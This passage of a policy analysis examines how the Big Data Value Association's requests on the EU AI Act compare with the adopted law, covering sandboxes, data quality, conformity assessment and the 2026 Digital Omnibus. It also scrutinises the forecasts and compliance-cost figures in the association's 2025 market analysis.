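BDVA called the plan for regulatory sandboxes "a major advance in European law", but it found the conditions for using them unclear. For start-ups, it wanted the law to define who was eligible, how long the scheme lasted and, "above all", which obligations participants could ignore. In 2019 it had proposed one such exemption, from having to prove security measures during tests. In 2021 the only obligations it named were the data rules, which it separately suggested suspending.

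A list would help both start-ups and the public. A start-up that does not know which duties apply may stay away or learn about them through a fine. When exemptions are in the law, citizens and members of parliament can object to them, whereas they may never hear about an informal concession by a national authority.

BDVA also asked the Commission not to leave all decisions on sandboxes to the member states, because they might compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules. It said this had already happened with tax and the GDPR in Ireland and Luxembourg. For example, if one country waived human oversight in its sandbox and its neighbour did not, developers would have a reason to move to the first country and could later sell the resulting product in both.

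This is some of the best evidence in the response that BDVA wanted more than to keep duties to a minimum. But common rules only stop countries from undercutting one another, and they could still be lax everywhere. A long list of EU-wide exemptions would have satisfied both of BDVA's requests. Many of its members also had a commercial reason to oppose a race to the bottom, since they would have lost out to competitors in the most permissive country.

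BDVA further asked for close monitoring of whether sandboxes helped innovation. It also wanted the tests to cover a system's whole life, because traditional sandboxes focus on risks before a product reaches the market. A model that passes every sandbox test may perform worse a year later, when its users or their circumstances have changed.

Lawmakers adopted much of this approach. The 2024 text required every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states, by 2 August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 58* requires the Commission to set common rules on eligibility, procedures and conditions, expressly to avoid fragmentation. SMEs normally take part for free, authorities must answer applications within three months, and participation has the same legal effect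 throughout the EU.

Article 57 protects sandbox participants from administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but the Act contains no general list of suspended duties. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause. The protection may also matter less than it seems, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market or into use, and sandbox tests happen before that. Article 59 is more valuable to some developers because it lets them reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions and only for certain systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as public health.

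Common rules have not yet resolved BDVA's concern about diverging national schemes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, still lists fragmentation among the challenges.

### The adopted text

The table compares BDVA's main requests with the law as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Article | BDVA's request | Adopted text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
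| 3: definition | Narrower definition, closer to technical standards | Covers systems that infer how to produce outputs, and leaves out simpler traditional software | Close |
| 2: research | Freedom to publish models for academic purposes | Exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research | Partial |
| 10: data quality | "Adequate efforts", and a short suspension for new services | Best possible effort on errors and completeness, with no suspension | Partial |
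| 43: substantial modification | Certification of a company's process | New assessment still required | None |
| 57–59: sandboxes | Listed exemptions and common EU rules | Common rules, protection from fines and limited reuse of personal data | Close on common rules, partial on exemptions |

The new definition drops the list of techniques. Recital 12 excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", so the definition no longer covers a program that sorts files by fixed instructions. But it probably also excludes an employer's handwritten formula for scoring applicants, even though such a formula may discriminate.

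The research exemption covers only systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of research, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. That does not fully settle whether the exemption still applies to a published model that a company later uses. A separate exemption for free and open-source systems helps, but it excludes those placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems.

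Article 10 of the AI Act sets a stricter standard for data quality than BDVA's wording. Data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The qualifier "to the best extent possible" applies only to freedom from errors and completeness, and it demands more than BDVA's "adequate efforts". Lawmakers thus accepted BDVA's argument about errors without relaxing the duty to choose relevant data. They did not suspend Article 10 for new services, but they added rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. These rules normally require the informed consent of the people involved, so they follow the clinical trial model more closely than BDVA's suggestion did.

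BDVA got the least of what it asked for on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* keeps the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider defined the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The exception was already in the proposal, as the old version in Algolia's *Article 43* shows, so it was not a concession to BDVA. BDVA did not mention the exception in its response.

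Even the close matches are poor evidence of influence, because many others wanted the same things. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) called the Act's definition of AI too broad and recommended the Expert Group's version. European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national AI associations, also called the definition too broad, and DOT Europe (2021) wanted clearer definitions and more practical rules on training data. Hungary, Ireland and France's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a set of comments on the draft from governments with a vote in the Council, includes a call to rethink the definition.

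Lawmakers also had nearly three years to hear from other groups before reaching a political agreement in December 2023 (European Sources Online). Two months before the agreement, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) was still pressing for a definition in line with international frameworks. A request that few others made would be a better test of BDVA's influence. The best candidate is process-based certification, which lawmakers did not adopt.

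### BDVA between DIGITALEUROPE and BEUC

DIGITALEUROPE and the consumer federation BEUC published papers on the proposal within about two months of BDVA's. DIGITALEUROPE's corporate members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Siemens, which also belonged to BDVA. DIGITALEUROPE's August paper was a first assessment, with detailed recommendations to follow.

BDVA sided with industry on the definition of AI. Like BDVA, DIGITALEUROPE thought the proposal covered too much ordinary software, and it suggested limiting the definition to techniques that might pose a high risk. BDVA preferred a definition taken from technical standards, which was a milder change. BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) defended the broad definition and opposed changing the list of techniques, but it agreed that a spreadsheet with statistical formulas should not count as AI and proposed saying so in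 a recital. The final text gave each of the three groups part of what it had asked for.

BEUC also noticed that a broad definition of AI would limit national rules, because the proposal stopped member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, including the many on which it imposed hardly any duties. A narrower definition leaves more software open to national rules, which is a drawback for companies that want a single European rulebook.

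BDVA came closest to a middle position on data quality. DIGITALEUROPE called the requirements "almost impossible to achieve in practice". It argued that a system's user could often judge better than its provider whether data was representative, and that developers sometimes needed flawed data to prepare a system for real conditions. BDVA agreed that perfect data was impossible but asked for quality metrics and for fairness measures that went beyond the data. BEUC wanted companies to use proper training data and have mechanisms for avoiding bias and errors. It also wanted reliability and accuracy to be binding principles for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

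They also disagreed about who should settle such questions. BEUC objected to letting technical standards determine which biases the law prohibits, because industry dominates the standards bodies and consumer groups lack the money and expertise to take part. It wanted detailed rules in the Act itself. BDVA relied heavily on standards for its metrics, but it also suggested that lawmakers distinguish legitimate from unfair bias, which was closer to BEUC's position. BDVA accepted the Commission's plan to issue common specifications where standards were missing or inadequate. DIGITALEUROPE opposed the plan because it would have reduced industry's role in working out the technical details.

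BDVA's position on conformity assessment was the furthest from BEUC's. BEUC wanted an outside body to assess every high-risk system, because a company that checks its own product has an interest in getting it to market quickly. It also wanted the results sent to the authorities and published before the system went on sale. DIGITALEUROPE, the federation that represented Amazon and Google, complained about the cost of repeated assessments and asked for a clearer definition of "substantial modification". BDVA went further and proposed abolishing repeated assessments.

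## The 2025 market analysis of trustworthy AI under the AI Act

When BDVA returned to the AI Act in December 2025, the Act was law, but its main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) examined whether the Act could help European companies sell AI and what else those companies would need, rather than proposing new wording for the Act.

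### Authors and evidence

Members of etami, BDVA's task force on ethical and trustworthy AI, wrote the 2025 market analysis. Etami began in 2021 as a project of ten industrial partners and seven academic and research institutions, according to the *etami* page of MIRMI, a robotics institute in Munich. About two-thirds of the analysis's 28 named authors worked for universities or research centres, and the rest for Volkswagen and several technology and consulting firms. One of the four reviewers was from Intel.

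The task force relied on published forecasts, official statistics, policy documents and press reports and collected no data itself. Some of its references do not support the figures beside them. For example, Byrne and colleagues wrote that the European AI market might pass €190 billion before the end of the decade, but cited a 2021 forecast that worldwide AI software sales would reach $62.5 billion in 2022. They also reported that more than a third of European businesses used AI in 2023, then cited Eurostat's figure of 8% for the same year as confirmation of the trend. Eurostat's figure is safer to use. It covers firms with at least ten employees and rose to 13.5% in 2024.

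### Trust as a selling point

Byrne and colleagues described Europe's position as a "conditional opportunity". Companies that learn to comply with the AI Act early could become preferred suppliers in fields where buyers already demand reliability, such as healthcare and finance. If other countries copy the Act, these companies would be ready for the new rules there too. But this depends on three things that Europe lacks:

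- **Money:** Venture capital funds invested about $8 billion in EU AI start-ups in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China.
- **Skills:** In a 2024 survey of EU financial firms, 78% of managers said their teams lacked the ability to integrate generative AI.
- **Coherent rules:** One product may fall under the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, with no clear division of responsibilities between them.

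This is more careful than BDVA's early papers, which treated European values as an advantage and said little about what else companies needed. The central claim still lacks evidence, because the task force did not show that customers pay more for trustworthy AI. It pointed instead to growing sales of auditing and bias-detection tools. Those sales are income for the auditor but a cost for the company that buys the audit, and the law creates much of the demand. The conclusions also contain evidence against the claim, since they describe Europeans as unwilling to pay for software and content when "free" services that put their privacy at risk are available.

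The sector chapters give the argument mixed support. It is most plausible in healthcare, where a hospital can't easily judge a diagnostic tool and may rely on a certificate, although every competing tool will eventually need the same certificate. Banks seem in no hurry to get ahead, as only 11% of financial firms said in late 2024 that they were fully prepared for the Act. In retail, most uses carry little risk and the main duties concern transparency, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Compliance is inexpensive but doesn't set a shop apart from its competitors. The introduction predicts lighter regulatory pressure in manufacturing and energy, but the chapters on those sectors classify AI that controls machinery around people or serves critical infrastructure as high-risk.

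The analysis lists regulation as a strength, a weakness, an opportunity and a threat. Regulation sets a precedent for other countries, may slow companies down, could help European auditors sell their services abroad, and might lead foreign firms to withhold their best products. Byrne and colleagues also worried that regulators without enough capacity could let non-compliant systems onto the market, and they criticised European developers for involving users and affected communities too little in design. These concerns suggest that the group wanted more than lighter rules.

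### Eight priorities

The task force set eight priorities for Europe:

| Priority | Type |
|---|---|
| Raise late-stage capital for European AI companies | Investment |
| Make rules coherent and stop them from blocking innovation, especially for SMEs | Regulation |
| Build European computing and data infrastructure | Investment |
| Support fair access to shared computing and data | Investment |
| Promote trust as a competitive advantage | Communication |
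| Use Europe's languages and cultures in model design | Design |
| Work with like-minded countries on standards and research | Partly regulation |
| Keep and attract talent through research funding and incentives | Investment |

Half of the list is requests for investment, and BDVA's members would receive some of it. The association belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. Daniel Alonso of BDVA told HiPEAC that most organisations hosting AI Factories, EU-backed centres that support AI developers, were BDVA members.

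The priority on regulation does not name any rule to change. The conclusions are a little more specific and call for tighter oversight of dominant companies so that customers do not become locked in to their services. This would mean more regulation, although it would probably fall mainly on American cloud providers and would help many of BDVA's European members.

### Conflicting forecasts

Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that no independent data existed on the growth of trustworthy AI. They used forecasts for related markets as a substitute, but those forecasts disagree:

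| Worldwide market | Starting value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk management | $2.1 billion (2023) | None given |
| AI trust, risk and security management | $2.34 billion (2024) | $7.44 billion (2030) |
| AI governance, first forecast | $0.89 billion (2024) | $5.78 billion (2029) |
| AI governance, second forecast | None given | $4.3 billion (2033) |

The second governance forecast is lower than the first, although it extends four years further. The forecasters may have counted different products, but the task force did not explain the differences. A start-up deciding whether to sell auditing software could not tell from these numbers how large its market would be.

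The forecasts for AI as a whole have the same problem. The task force called a prediction of €61 billion for Europe in 2030 "even more bullish" than one of €186 billion in 2033. But under the €186 billion forecast, the market starts at €26.3 billion in 2024 and grows by 24% a year, so it would already reach about €96 billion in 2030. To pass €190 billion by then, it would have to grow by about 39% a year, above the 25% to 35% that the task force considered typical.

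### Compliance costs

Byrne and colleagues gave three cost estimates for providers of high-risk systems:

- €6,000 to €7,000 per system for internal work, such as documentation and risk management
- €3,500 to €7,500 for an outside conformity assessment
- €190,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products

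They attributed all three to the Commission's impact assessment, but the third comes from a study that the Commission ordered, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission officials said they had left quality systems out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI already had them.

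Renda and colleagues based their estimates on the time staff would spend on each new task. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a company pays the full set-up cost only if it has no quality system. Such a company then pays an estimated €71,400 a year for maintenance, which the task force left out. CEPS also put the cost of meeting the Act's other main requirements at 17% of investment for a company that does not yet meet any of them. The Commission's explanatory memorandum used an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and 17% of that is about €29,000. The lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 is therefore presumably for a company that already does much of the work.

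On the task force's figures, a small firm with one high-risk system would face these initial costs:

| | Has a quality system | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Outside assessment | €3,500–7,500 | €3,500–7,500 |
| Quality system | €0 | €190,000–330,000 |
| **Total** | **€9,500–14,500** | **€199,500–344,500** |

A firm without a quality system pays more than 20 times as much as a firm that already has one, and setting one up costs more than an average AI system is worth. Five years of maintenance would add €357,000. A maker of medical devices already needs a quality system under other EU law, while a start-up that screens CVs probably has none. The start-up could normally assess its own product, but this would save it at most €7,500.

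Using publicly funded innovation hubs and testing facilities can reduce an SME's costs from €301,200 to €229,444, according to an estimate reported by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. This supports BDVA's 2021 request for such facilities. The Act also lets microenterprises meet parts of the quality-system requirement in a simplified way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an information site about the law.

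The task force was right that compliance could be prohibitive for some small firms, but the problem is narrower than it suggested. CEPS assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission concluded that the Act would not affect most SMEs, according to *AI Act* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise. All these estimates were made before the high-risk rules applied, so nobody has yet compared them with what companies spend.

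### Two mistakes about the law

Byrne and colleagues wrote that a company selling CV-screening software could reduce its duties by requiring a human to oversee the final hiring decision. This is almost certainly wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Article 6 exempts a listed system only if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's job performance. Software that scores applicants would therefore not qualify, though software that only converts CVs to the same file format might.

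A human signature may also change little in practice. If the software passes 20 of 500 applications to a manager, the manager chooses among those 20 and may never see the other 480. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as the task force explained earlier in the chapter, so a company that adds it still has to meet its other duties.

The second mistake concerns the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but the task force called it "proposed" and expected it to increase demand for liability insurance. The Commission withdrew it that October. Companies can still face claims under national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, so some demand for insurance may remain.

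### The Digital Omnibus

The task force did not mention the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, a few weeks before the analysis came out. The package contains two proposed regulations to simplify EU digital law, one amending the AI Act and the other data laws, including the GDPR. It is directly relevant to the task force's call for coherent rules.

The part on AI is now law. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

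| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a year later than first planned |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, 16 months late |
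| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, a year late |

The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. They published the first standard in October 2026. It covers quality management systems, the most expensive item in the task force's estimates. The other standards are still in development.

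The part on data has moved more slowly. It would adjust the definition of personal data and clarify that companies may rely on "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the EESC, an EU advisory body. Euronews (2026) reported in April that many privacy advocates and data protection authorities remained sceptical of even limited changes to the GDPR.

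BDVA does not seem to have taken a public position on either part. In his interview with HiPEAC, Alonso discussed the Data Union Strategy, which the Commission published alongside the Omnibus, but not the Omnibus itself.

### DIGITALEUROPE's call for a pause

DIGITALEUROPE was much more direct. In its 16 February paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), the federation asked lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules in a separate, fast-tracked law and then take their time over the rest of the Act. It argued that companies could not realistically comply while standards were missing and several member states had yet to set up their authorities. It also feared that lawmakers would rush through weak reforms to secure the delay.

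The federation wanted AI in regulated products to fall under the existing laws for each sector. It also wanted lawmakers to remove registration duties, overlapping impact assessments and rules on access to source code where it thought these added work without improving safety. Lawmakers kept the delay and the reforms in one regulation, but they adopted the two dates that DIGITALEUROPE had asked for. Unlike the original proposal, the final text also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so the federation may have got part of what it wanted for individual sectors.

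Other critics also thought the Omnibus did too little. In January, Orgalim, a federation of technology industries, complained in *Data & AI Omnibuses* (2026) that it lacked ambition. After the Omnibus was adopted, the legal scholar Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said the EU had only gained time.

Byrne and colleagues did not ask for a pause or for the removal of any duty. They reported a complaint by executives of Siemens, Airbus and SAP that inflexible rules raise costs and drive talent away, but added that large companies might turn compliance into an advantage. The contrast arises partly because a market analysis has less reason than a lobbying paper to list articles for deletion. Siemens, a member of both associations, could also leave the demands for specific changes to DIGITALEUROPE.
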